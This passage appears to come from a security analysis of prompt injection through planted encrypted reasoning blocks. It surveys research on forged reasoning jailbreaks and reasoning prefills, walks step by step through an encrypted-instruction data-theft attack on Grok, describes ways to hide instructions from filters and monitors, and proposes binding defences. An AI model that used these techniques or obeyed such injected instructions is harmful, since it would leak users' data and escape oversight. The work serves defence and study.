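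Results from Fei and colleagues suggest that an injection is more likely to get through without a warning if it is carried into the summary of a compacted conversation. They examined security software that uses the user's request to work out what an agent may do. Claude Code and Codex insert the summary as a user message, and the summary took the place of the user's latest request after all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. The security software therefore treats the summary as the user's own words. In one scenario, the user had specified an account for the rent, but the agent also read a notice that gave a different one. After a leading model compacted the conversation, the software allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases when one model drew up the permissions and 59% when another did. It never allowed the payment when it worked from the user's actual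 words.

The summarising models usually flagged text that gave them orders, but they rarely flagged a false account number, which looks like any other data. If models treat injected text similarly when they reason, a comment ordering the coding agent to upload passwords would often enter the block with a warning attached, while one giving the wrong address for the project's test server might enter without a warning.

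Compaction and reasoning serve different purposes, which limits the comparison. A summary is supposed to preserve whatever later work might need, so it tends to retain names, numbers and open tasks. Reasoning focuses on the next step, so the model may mention a comment only briefly or not at all. Self-written injection could therefore be less frequent than the compaction figures suggest. It would also be harder to investigate, because a user can read a summary and correct a false account number in it, but can't read or correct an encrypted block.

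## Why a model acts on text it takes for its own reasoning

A planted block does harm only if the model acts on its contents. After decryption, the block is ordinary text in the context, so experiments with readable reasoning can help explain why a model would act on it. In these experiments, false reasoning sometimes changed a model's behavior a great deal and sometimes had no effect.

### How reasoning influences the answer

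A language model has no record of which text it wrote. It computes each new token from the tokens before it, and reasoning that it generated a minute ago enters this computation in the same way as reasoning from somebody else. Let H stand for the conversation so far, R for the reasoning, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the answer is then

P(y₁ … yₙ | H, R) = P(y₁ | H, R) × P(y₂ | H, R, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | H, R, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

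The reasoning R appears in every factor, so changing it can affect every word of the answer. The factors don't include where R came from. The markers around R are also tokens, but they indicate only that the server put the text in the reasoning channel, so any sign that someone else wrote it would have to be in the text itself.

Reasoning models learn to act on their reasoning during training, when developers reward them largely for correct final answers. A model that worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one would earn no reward, so training favors answers that follow from the reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that this reliance is the whole purpose of a separate reasoning role. It also warns that a model that learned to distrust anything resembling reasoning would have to distrust its own.

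False reasoning can contain an instruction that the model later follows, such as a rule that the coding agent should upload a copy of every file it edits. It can also contain a conclusion, such as that the agent has already checked the upload address and found that it belongs to the user's company. The model may then skip a check that would have stopped the upload.

Most of the published experiments test inherited conclusions. They are jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to make a model fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. The user's message contains the request, and the false reasoning contains the decision to comply. The two planted-block demonstrations tested instructions instead, since the new request never mentioned an upload.

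### Forged reasoning outside the reasoning channel

Ye and colleagues studied how a model distinguishes its own reasoning from other text. They put forged reasoning in a user message or a web page, where the server's markers identified it as outside material. For each harmful request, another language model wrote a justification for complying, in the style of the target model's reasoning. The researchers submitted each forgery once, without refining it.

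Forged reasoning made six OpenAI models more likely to comply with requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful requests. The models complied with 0–4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17–52%.

In another experiment, an agent that could run commands had to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload a file of secrets from the agent's computer. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts with every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the command, success rose to 56–70%. This partly makes up for the control missing from the planted-block demonstrations, because it compares the same instruction with and without reasoning.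 However, the reasoning here was readable and outside the reasoning channel.

The success of a forgery depended much more on its style than on the quality of its argument. Forgeries that gave an absurd reason for complying, such as the color of the user's clothes, succeeded in 60% of cases, compared with 63% for those that gave a plausible reason. When another model rephrased the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the typical features of the target's reasoning, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

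Ye and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the models. They took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. On this material they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's role from the model's internal state at that token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token t with internal state hₜ, the researchers define

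CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

The probe estimates the probability that the model represents a token as its own reasoning. In a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning tokens averaged 85% with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning tokens again averaged 85%. In the jailbreak tests, forged reasoning averaged 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rephrased forgeries.

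The researchers use the term role confusion for a model giving text the authority of the role it sounds like, regardless of how the text is marked. The forgeries with the lowest CoTness succeeded 9% of the time and those with the highest 90%. The 626 attempts mixed original and rephrased forgeries, which already differed in both style and success, and this weakens the evidence. A test with agents partly avoids this problem by using the same upload command in 1,000 attempts and varying only the surrounding text, for instance by claiming that the user had written the command. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the model's internal representation of the command became more like that of user text. The relation also held among just the attempts that claimed the user had written the command.

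If the markers add almost nothing to text that already sounds like reasoning, as these results suggest, an attacker might gain much of a planted block's influence by writing convincing reasoning into a web page. The main advantage of the encrypted block would then be that nobody can read or filter it. However, Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and didn't compare how often a model obeys the same forgery inside and outside the reasoning channel.

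### Reasoning inserted into the channel itself

In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek put false reasoning where a model's own reasoning would normally be, but this alone had almost no effect. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, another collection for testing jailbreaks. An older model without safety training wrote a plan for fulfilling each request, and the researchers added a final sentence announcing a helpful answer.

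In some conditions the researchers also wrote the first words of the visible answer, using either the same agreeable opening for every request or one tailored to the request. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash had an editable reasoning field, so for Gemini and Claude they put imitation reasoning, with markers they typed themselves, at the start of the visible answer. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model produced a substantially harmful answer.

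| Inserted text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed opening | 78 | 19 | 1 |
| Fixed opening and reasoning | 99 | 65 | 1 |
| Tailored opening | 83 | 56 | 1 |
| Tailored opening and reasoning | 97 | 76 | 0 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the answers, including its own. One of the researchers rated 100 of them by hand and agreed with the model on 92.

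According to the researchers, reasoning alone fails because it ends with a finished sentence. Many continuations are likely at that point, including the start of a refusal that the model learned in safety training. If the text instead stops partway through an opening that agrees to help, most of the likely continuations comply. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure the probabilities.

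The contrast with Ye and colleagues probably has several causes. Their forgeries imitated the target's style and were much less effective when rephrased, whereas the reasoning in this study came from an unrelated model. Their forgeries also gave a reason why the request was permissible, while the plans in this study described how to carry it out and left open whether it was permissible. The two studies had no models in common, and the near-immunity of Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

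In both jailbreak studies, the false reasoning had to overcome a refusal that the model had learned in training. Reasoning alone failed in this study, but that does not mean a planted rule about backing up files would fail, because such a rule sounds harmless and may not trigger a refusal at all. Adding an opening to the model's answer would not suit every attack. Some Claude and Gemini models still allowed it in July 2026, but the opening is readable, and the attacker would need to control the request when the model starts its answer.

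*Hidden in thought* (Khalil, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) also reports that transferable pieces of reasoning can induce harmful behavior. Panfilov and colleagues cite it as an example of inserting compliant thoughts into an otherwise malicious exchange.

### A few words of Claude's reasoning in another model

Inserted reasoning can also change a model's answer without containing any instruction. Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave small pieces of it to two open-weight models, Kimi-K3 and Inkling. They used 30 expert-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam, half of them in STEM.

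For each problem, the other model started with the first 1% of Opus's reasoning inserted into its reasoning channel, then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. In one geometry problem, the inserted text was only four words, which stated that the problem was a known one.

They compared the answers by counting the single words, word pairs and word triples that an answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They drew batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, took the highest overlap in each batch, and averaged the results. The inserted words raised Kimi-K3's overlap with Opus from 0.160 to 0.305 on the STEM problems and from 0.203 to 0.289 on the other problems. Its overlap rose on 29 of the 30 problems. Inkling's overlap went from 0.205 to 0.217 on the STEM problems and from 0.239 to 0.241 on the others, and neither change was statistically significant.

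The researchers also gave Kimi-K3 the start of Inkling's reasoning and Inkling the start of Kimi-K3's. After correcting for eight comparisons, they found that neither model's answers moved significantly toward the other's. The effect on Kimi-K3 therefore does not seem to be a general result of inserting another model's reasoning.

One possible explanation is that Kimi-K3's developers trained it on Claude's output, so a few typical words were enough to bring back a style it had already learned. Panfilov and colleagues ran the test because they suspected this, but they emphasise that the results cannot establish the cause. The set of problems was small, and the decoded reasoning may not have matched the original exactly.

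The test also measured only style. Kimi-K3 wrote more like Opus, but it wasn't given a rule to follow or a false conclusion to adopt, so the test doesn't show whether it would have obeyed. The most useful result for planted blocks may be that the same few words changed one model's answers considerably and left the other's almost unchanged. If familiarity with the source explains this difference, a block might have more influence on a model from the same company as the model that wrote it, since their training data probably overlaps, but no experiment has tested this.

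### Reasoning with no visible effect

Most of the encrypted blocks that Green replayed in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* had no visible effect on the output. The server may have discarded some of them, but others may have been irrelevant to the new conversation. Reasoning about a social security number shouldn't change the answer to an unrelated question, so a model that reads and uses such a block may still behave as if it were missing.

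The replays in which models kept a secret would be stronger evidence if the models had read the reasoning, because an instruction from the old session would then have overridden the current user's wishes. This is how a planted block is supposed to work. But the models may also have been reluctant to reveal anything that looked like a secret.

A model's answer may depend little on its reasoning, even when the model has read it. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) tested this in pilot experiments on small sets of arithmetic, logic and question-answering tasks. Researchers replaced the internal states of the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning, then measured how the likelihood of the answer changed. The answers often depended only weakly on the reasoning, especially in question answering. In some arithmetic and logic tasks, only short stretches of the reasoning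 mattered.

A planted argument for the wrong answer may therefore not change the result if the model can answer the question without reasoning. This is less of a problem for an attacker who plants an instruction containing details the model could not get elsewhere. In the PowerPoint test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol could not have worked out the attacker's web address from a request for a closing slide.

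### Whether models notice inserted reasoning

A model that recognised a planted thought as foreign could ignore it or warn the user. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested for this recognition in four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large version of Qwen3. The models worked on science, mathematics and general knowledge problems. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and told the models that someone might have altered their reasoning.

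The models were usually only slightly better than chance at spotting changes to their reasoning. On two of the three problem sets, most of their results were not significantly better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Replacing all of the reasoning with another model's reasoning on the same problem gave similar results. Without a warning, the models performed at chance. They were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, so they probably relied on general signs that something was odd.

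When the researchers told the models that they had inserted an irrelevant sentence, the models picked out the right step in 42.5–89.5% of cases on general knowledge problems, but they located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. In a separate test, the models did well below chance at detecting an inserted step that was on topic but did not follow from the reasoning. An attacker can take advantage of this by planting a rule that suits the victim's likely task, as the PowerPoint rule did. Napa and colleagues also describe informal tests from 2025 in which two models rarely flagged edits to their reasoning, but did so more often if the edit contradicted an instruction or affected a decision.

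Newer models sometimes do better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice across all seven phrasings. Then they inserted unfinished reasoning that favored the other option and let the model continue.

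Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases. In the rest, it settled on a choice it had not made in any of its seven earlier answers, which is a fairly direct example of an inherited conclusion. When the researchers asked it afterward whether someone had inserted the text, it recognised about 35% of the insertions and raised no false alarms. With the most helpful prompting they tried, it recognised 95%. The API does not let customers edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the inserted thoughts in the visible answer between typed markers, which they acknowledge is not equivalent to editing the hidden reasoning.

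Noticing an insertion was largely separate from resisting it. In 25% of the cases, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted reasoning as foreign. In 11%, it identified the reasoning as foreign but had followed it anyway. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, and a conflict with their usual preference mainly affected whether they resisted it.

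A planted block would be hard to detect by its style, since a model from the same company wrote it. The model might still resist a rule that conflicts with its usual behavior, but the user might not learn why. In another of the study's tests, models continued conversations after the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's messages. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned the replacement without being asked.

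Less direct evidence suggests that warnings may not be enough. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed the internal activations of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the text of their requests. For instance, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone wrote one about quarks. In the four models whose poems Ou scored, a warning that named the real topic restored it in only 3% of cases. Some models explained the discrepancy by assuming that the user had changed their mind. An attacker with a planted block cannot edit activations, and the models were much smaller than those behind commercial APIs. The result therefore shows only that a model can fail to correct a false belief about its task when the truth is in its context.

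### From readable reasoning to decrypted blocks

After the server decrypts a block and puts the text in the reasoning channel, the model processes it as it would readable reasoning in the same place. The basic mechanism should therefore carry over to planted blocks, but the success rates depend on conditions that those blocks do not share.

Some of the differences help the attacker. A planted block contains text that a real model wrote as reasoning, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate a model's style as a forger does. The block also avoids the conflict between style and markers that Ye and colleagues created. The attacker can also choose a rule that sounds harmless, while the jailbreak studies used requests that models had learned to refuse.

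Other differences make the attack harder. The attacker cannot choose the exact words of the reasoning or cut it off mid-sentence to force a particular continuation. Position also matters. Brůna and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, inserted reasoning immediately before the point where the model continued, which corresponds to a block in the current turn. A block in a past turn is followed by a finished answer and a new user message, so a conclusion about the earlier question may no longer matter. A standing rule can still apply, which makes instructions more promising content for past-turn blocks.

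Much of the detailed evidence also comes from open models, not from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, the models in the planted-block demonstrations. The tests on Claude and Gemini used imitation reasoning in the visible answer. Under the same attack, susceptibility ranged from almost zero to nearly 100% across models, so these rates cannot predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7 would obey a planted instruction.

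## How this differs from other prompt injection

Attackers hid instructions from people years before anyone planted one in an encrypted reasoning block. To compare the methods, suppose someone wants the coding agent in the running example to end every reply with the word VIOLET. This harmless instruction is the same in all five channels below. Depending on the channel, it may be readable to the user, the application (the developer's software, which acts as the client), an input filter that checks incoming text for suspicious instructions, the provider or the model.

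### One instruction in five channels

All of them can read an instruction in a user message. The model gives it the authority of a user's request and will normally obey it, though the user may not have written it. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website adds a prompt to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT.

When the injection is on a web page, the instruction might be a sentence in documentation that the agent opens while fixing the test. It enters the context as a tool result, which the application, the filter, the provider and the model can all read. The user could also open the page and read it, but will probably look only at the agent's answer. The model is supposed to treat the sentence as data and not obey it.

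An attacker can hide the sentence from the user by putting it in a comment in the page's source code, which browsers don't display. Greshake and colleagues found that hidden text on a page worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat in their tests. The comment doesn't hide the sentence from a filter that checks the same text the model receives.

Invisible characters can hide an instruction even in plain text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that take up no space on the screen, which an attacker can use as a code for ordinary letters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested two such codes on five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all older than the ones that obeyed planted blocks. The models had to answer 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a different word.

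Without hints or tools, the models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run Python code, which can decode the characters, the rate was 0–11%. It came close to 100% for some models when the system message also told them about the hidden instruction, but an attacker who controls only a web page can't write the system message. The encoding mattered too. Even with tools and hints, GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in one of the two encodings, while Claude Opus 4 always did.

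A filter can remove invisible characters before the model receives them. Graves warns against removing all of them, because some emoji and Indic scripts need them, and recommends looking for the patterns that the codes produce. These codes also make the text harder for the model to read. A planted block doesn't have this problem, because the server decrypts it and gives the model ordinary words.

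Encryption can also hide an instruction on a web page. The attacker publishes the ciphertext and the key, and asks the agent to decrypt the ciphertext with its code execution tool. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, suggesting that a model could run a program whose output was the malicious prompt. The word VIOLET isn't readable on the page, although anyone could decrypt it with the key published there. Once the agent runs the code, the instruction is in the tool's output, where the provider and any application that handles the output can read it.

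The user, the application and the application's filter cannot read the instruction in a planted block at any stage. Only the provider and the model can read it, after the server decrypts the block.

| Source | Role in the context | Who can read it | Where a filter could act | Persistence across turns | Evidence left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message | User | Everyone | On the message, before the model runs | As long as the client resends the message | The message |
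| Web page | Tool result | Everyone, if the user opens the page | On the tool result | Until the client drops or summarises the result | The page's text in the log |
| Text hidden from people | Tool result | Everyone except the user | On the tool result, if the filter checks the raw text | Until the client drops or summarises the result | The hidden text in the raw log |
| Ciphertext with its key | Tool result, first encrypted and then readable | Nobody before decryption; afterward, anyone who can see the tool's output | On the tool's output | Until the client drops or summarises the output | The ciphertext, the key, the code and the decrypted text |
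| Planted block | The model's own reasoning | The provider and the model, after decryption | At the provider, after decryption; the application can only drop the block unread | One turn if the model discards old reasoning, otherwise as long as the client resends the block | A block that only the provider can decrypt |

In a self-written injection, the instruction moves from one channel to another, in this case from the web page to the reasoning block. To keep the sentence about VIOLET out of that block, the application's filter must catch it on the page before the model reads it.

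### One stream of text

In every channel, the sentence about VIOLET becomes ordinary tokens in the same sequence as the user's request. For this reason, Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted web pages to running arbitrary code. According to the August 2026 news report *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, developers have had to rely on guardrails that flag suspicious instructions and forbid the model from carrying them out.

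Encryption can prevent a guardrail from recognising the instruction, though it does not cause this weakness. A planted block also changes the role in which the instruction arrives, but the experiments on role confusion suggest that the role may matter less than the style of the text.

### How often ordinary injection succeeds

Ordinary indirect injection still works on leading models, but usually in only a small share of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent a legitimate task and let the attacker write part of an email, web page, file or other outside text. The attacker had to make the agent do something harmful, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final answer also had to conceal it.

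Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also turned reasoning off for most of the models, so the competition gives little indication of how reasoning affects the risk.

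An attacker who can try repeatedly has a better chance. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces benchmark results from July, apparently Anthropic's own. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that obeyed the planted PowerPoint rule, succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

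These rates depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. Agents carried out the plausible-looking instructions in *Skill-Inject* far more often. The planted-block demonstrations used similar instructions and have no published success rate, so comparing them with a 0.2% rate would not show that reasoning blocks are hundreds of times more dangerous. Still, as ordinary injection becomes harder, attackers have more reason to look for channels that filters can't read.

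### The Grok test

The closest relative of a planted block is an attack on Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft*, published by the security company in August 2026, describes the attack, which the company calls Cryptographic Context Injection:

1. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page.
2. The page contains encrypted instructions, the material for deriving the key, and a request to decrypt the instructions with Python.
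3. Grok runs the code, and the instructions come back as the tool's output.
4. The instructions ask Grok to create another "decryption key". This is really a template that Grok fills in with the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation.
5. Grok puts the "key" in a web address and opens it, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

Grok neither asked the user for confirmation nor displayed a warning. According to Cyber Security News, which got its figures from Adversa, the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts between June and August. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), a Russian report on the attack, gives the same figures and identifies the model as Grok 4.5 Fast. With about eight successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%,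 even if all the attempts were alike. Adversa sells a product that it says blocks the attack, so it has an interest in presenting the attack as serious.

The failures came mainly from decryption mistakes, not from a filter or Grok recognising the attack. This suggests that Grok obeyed most of the time once it could read the instructions. A planted block might then be more reliable than this attack, because the provider's server decrypts it and the model doesn't have to agree to run any code.

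Adversa AI offers two reasons for the attack's success. Filters examine text without running code, so they can check only the ciphertext. The model also treats the output of its own code as more trustworthy than a web page, which gives the decrypted instructions credibility they would not have had in the prompt. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with the same instructions in plain text, and Adversa reports no results from such a test. If Grok had refused the plain-text version, either a filter or the model itself could have been responsible.

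Grok had already leaked conversations in an attack that didn't use encryption. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a malicious image whose instructions made Grok send a user's chat messages to an outside server. Three volunteers reproduced the leak on the first try. xAI may have improved its filters since then, but the attack shows that Grok could follow an outsider's instructions without trusting decrypted text.

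Adversa AI also tested a variant on Gemini that resembles a planted block even more closely. The decrypted text looked like a Python error message and included first-person reasoning in which the model had already committed to answering a forbidden request. Gemini then wrote instructions for an incendiary weapon and encrypted them, so the output filter also received only ciphertext. But the forged reasoning reached Gemini as a tool result, and the attacker was the session's user. The success rate had dropped sharply by August, and Adversa doesn't know whether Google changed its filters, the model or both.

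The Grok attack used AES-GCM, one of the two encryption schemes that Green suspected behind Anthropic's reasoning blocks. The important difference is that Adversa's key material was on the web page, while only the provider holds the key to a planted block. Security software could therefore in principle have decrypted Adversa's instructions in advance, or checked the tool's output before the model read it. Only the provider can do either with a planted block. However, the attacker needs a block that the server will accept in the victim's conversation, while the attack on Grok required only a web page. Adversa could still reproduce the Grok attack on August 19, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, whereas the demonstrated planted-block attacks had stopped working by the time of publication.

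### Hidden causes and visible effects

Panfilov and colleagues call their attack an invisible prompt injection, and they claim in their post with Snyk that neither the user nor "simple monitors" detect it. The instruction is invisible to both, but its effects may be visible. Anyone who checked the script for the closing slide could have found a readable upload command. In the other demonstration, the agent repeatedly sent a file to an outside server, and these uploads would normally appear among its tool calls.

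Ordinary injection can have the opposite problem, where the cause is readable but the user doesn't notice the effect. In one competition scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the tool calls are usually on record, but the logs are so long and complicated that people can hardly check them.

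Other effects leave no record. If an attacker plants the thought that the agent has already verified an address, the agent may skip the verification, and the log will have no entry for it. A planted preference for one supplier might produce a recommendation that looks reasonable, so both the preference and its effect would be hidden from the user.

A user who notices the upload in the slide script can remove it before running the script, even without knowing where it came from. But they may think the model made a mistake and ask for a corrected version in the same conversation. If the model keeps old reasoning, the planted block is still in its context and could cause it to add an upload to the next script too. Starting a new conversation would remove the block, but the user has no obvious reason to do so.

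A reviewer, either a colleague or a monitoring program, can check what the model read or what it did. Searching the readable messages for malicious instructions will not reveal a planted block. Checking actions can still work, because an upload to an unknown server is suspicious whatever caused it. If the provider returns a summary of the victim's model's new reasoning, the planted rule might appear there, but this is not a reliable clue because the summaries leave out so much. Panfilov and colleagues recovered about five times as much reasoning from the blocks as the summaries contained.

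Adversa AI recommends watching for suspicious sequences, such as an agent reading untrusted content, running code and then contacting an unfamiliar server. In the Grok attack, the visit to the web page would start such a sequence. If the instructions came from a planted reasoning block instead, a monitor might detect only the contact with the server, unless it treated the imported trace as untrusted from the start.

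A planted block creates the greatest difficulty after the damage is done, when an investigator has to find the cause. Adversa AI published a screenshot of Grok's reasoning, in which Grok assembled the false key and opened the addresses. A full log of that attack could also include the ciphertext, the code and the decrypted instructions. After an attack with a planted block, the log would include the upload and several encrypted strings, any of which might contain the instruction.

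The investigator could detect a block that someone added later by comparing the trace with the original publisher's copy. The unencrypted header might also help, because some providers include the name of the model that wrote the block. In both demonstrations, one model wrote the block and a different model carried out the instruction, but an attacker could avoid leaving this clue by using the same model for both steps.

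Rerunning the conversation with and without the suspicious block would be a more direct test, but the investigator would need several runs of each version because results might differ by chance. The provider may have tightened its checks since the attack, so its server could reject or drop a block it accepted before. The investigator would then have to ask the provider to decrypt the block, which could confirm the instruction but might not identify who planted it.

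## Binding a block to its user, conversation and place

The planted blocks of July 2026 passed verification because their tags apparently covered the reasoning but not the conversation it came from. In an appendix to their paper, Panfilov and colleagues propose adding the missing facts to the associated data, so that a block fails verification if someone moves it. They do not report implementing this. Anthropic has since introduced similar checks, though they don't cover exactly the same things as the proposal.

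### The account

The simplest addition is the customer's account identifier. The server compares it with the account behind the current request and rejects the block if they differ, without needing a record of earlier requests.

The provider still has to decide what counts as one account. Anthropic, which now applies this rule to some models, automatically links accounts within the same parent organisation on its own platform, on AWS or on Google Cloud. Linked accounts can read each other's blocks, so colleagues can hand sessions to one another, but an attacker who takes over one colleague's account can also hand sessions to the others.

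### The session and the preceding block

Under account binding, customers can still move their own blocks between conversations. To restrict this, Panfilov and colleagues use a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same input always gives the same hash, a small change gives an entirely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

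In their design, each block's associated data includes a hash of the reasoning in the block before it. The published equation uses the symbol τ both for the reasoning and for the resulting hash. With Rₙ for the reasoning text in block n, and hₙ for the hash that the server stores with block n, it becomes

hₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(Rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The salts are extra values whose purpose the paper doesn't explain. Normally a salt prevents someone who sees a hash from testing guesses about the hashed text, which would be useful here because associated data is unencrypted.

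To check block n+1, the server decrypts block n, computes the hash from its text and the two identifiers, and compares the result with the stored hash. Panfilov and colleagues write that the chain also binds "each user turn", but their equation omits the user's messages, along with the system message, the tool results and the visible answers.

The hash hₙ₊₁ doesn't bind the whole history of reasoning either, because it depends only on the neighbouring block. If the client returns every block, the server can confirm the whole sequence by checking each adjacent pair. Replacing the inner part with H(Rₙ ‖ hₙ ‖ salt₂) would make each hash depend on all the earlier reasoning, though still not on the readable messages.

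A stateless server doesn't know which session a request belongs to, and the paper does not say where the server would get the session identifier. If the client supplies it, a customer can reuse an old one. If the server reads it from the block, a single old block placed in a new conversation looks like a continuation of its original session.

Elsewhere in the paper, Panfilov and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, which is to include the exact prompt and the preceding conversation in the tag. Anthropic's new check works roughly like this. According to Anthropic, the API checks that the system message, the tools and every message before a block are the same as when the model produced it. The fingerprint leaves out other reasoning blocks, but each block separately records the one before it. Anthropic has not published a formula, but the main part of the check behaves like

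hₙ = H(system ‖ tools ‖ M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ Mₖ)

where M₁ to Mₖ are the readable messages before block n. This full-history binding needs no session identifier, because the messages themselves identify the conversation.

### One block in four places

In the running example, the coding agent has produced two reasoning blocks. The first came before the question "Which file is it in?" and the second before the request to open `tests/test_auth.py`. Suppose the client returns the second block in different places:

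- *In its own conversation.* The account and session match. The server decrypts the first block, computes the hash and gets the value stored with the second block, so it accepts.
- *In another session of the same account.* The account matches, but the session identifier gives a different hash. The server rejects the block, provided it has a reliable way to identify the session.
- *In another account.* The server rejects the block because the accounts differ, even if the client has copied the entire conversation.
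- *In its own conversation, after an edit.* The client has changed "Fix the failing test." to "Delete the failing test." The equation contains neither sentence, so the server accepts the block.

| Where the client sends the block | Account binding alone | Equation with account, session and preceding block | Account and full-history binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own conversation | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
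| Its own conversation, with an earlier message edited | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Another session of the same account | Accepts | Rejects, if the server can identify the session | Rejects |
| Another account | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

An attacker can hide an instruction by editing the conversation. The attacker asks the model to think about a malicious rule, keeps the resulting block and replaces the request with something harmless. Under the equation, the block remains valid after this edit. Under full-history binding, it is valid only while the rule stays in the readable messages, where a person or a filter could find it. This makes the rule harder to hide, but a trace from a ten-hour run contains a lot of text, and the attacker could put the rule in a long tool result that hardly anyone would read.

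### Outcomes for the four attack routes

| Route | Account binding | Full-history binding |
|---|---|---|
| Imported trace | Stops it, unless the attacker's and victim's accounts are linked | Stops blocks from other conversations; an instruction in the trace itself must stay readable |
| Client-submitted block | Stops blocks from the visitor's own API account, but not blocks the application gave them | Stops blocks from other chats or from an edited chat |
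| Intermediary insertion | Stops blocks from the intruder's account, but not blocks made with the victim's credentials | Stops blocks made with a different history |
| Self-written injection | No effect | No effect while the history stays the same |

Account binding also prevents legitimate reuse of the reasoning in imported traces. Someone who resumes a stranger's research run keeps the readable messages but loses all the reasoning, so the agent may have to work out again why it took each step. Full-history binding alone would have stopped both planted-block demonstrations, even within one account, because the researchers placed each block after messages that had not produced it.

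Account binding is weakest against client-submitted blocks. All visitors to an application share the account of the company that runs it, and the provider sees only that account. A visitor who obtains a block from one chat can therefore submit it in another, and the accounts will match.

The provider can tell visitors apart only if the company supplies an identifier for each one. In October 2026 Anthropic launched user profiles, which let a platform identify the end customer each request is for. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) present them as a way to restrict or ban one customer without affecting the whole organisation. The profiles could also be used to bind reasoning blocks to individual customers, but Anthropic does not describe this use.

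An intruder who controls a relay often has the victim's API key too, because the relay needs it to forward requests. The intruder can then send the real conversation with one extra message, collect a block from the victim's own account and delete the message. Full-history binding defeats this, but a relay that handles every request could insert the extra message each time and hide it from the client, so the provider would always receive the same history. In that case the attacker has an ordinary prompt injection in readable text and no longer needs a planted block.

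Self-written injection still passes every check, but full-history binding makes it easier to remove. If the user finds the malicious comment from `tests/test_auth.py` and deletes it from the conversation, every later reasoning block becomes invalid, including any that restates the comment.

This works only if the client deletes the text. Anthropic's server can also clear old tool results at the client's request. The later blocks then stay valid because the API checks the history as the client sent it, so the comment would disappear from the model's context while its restatement remained.

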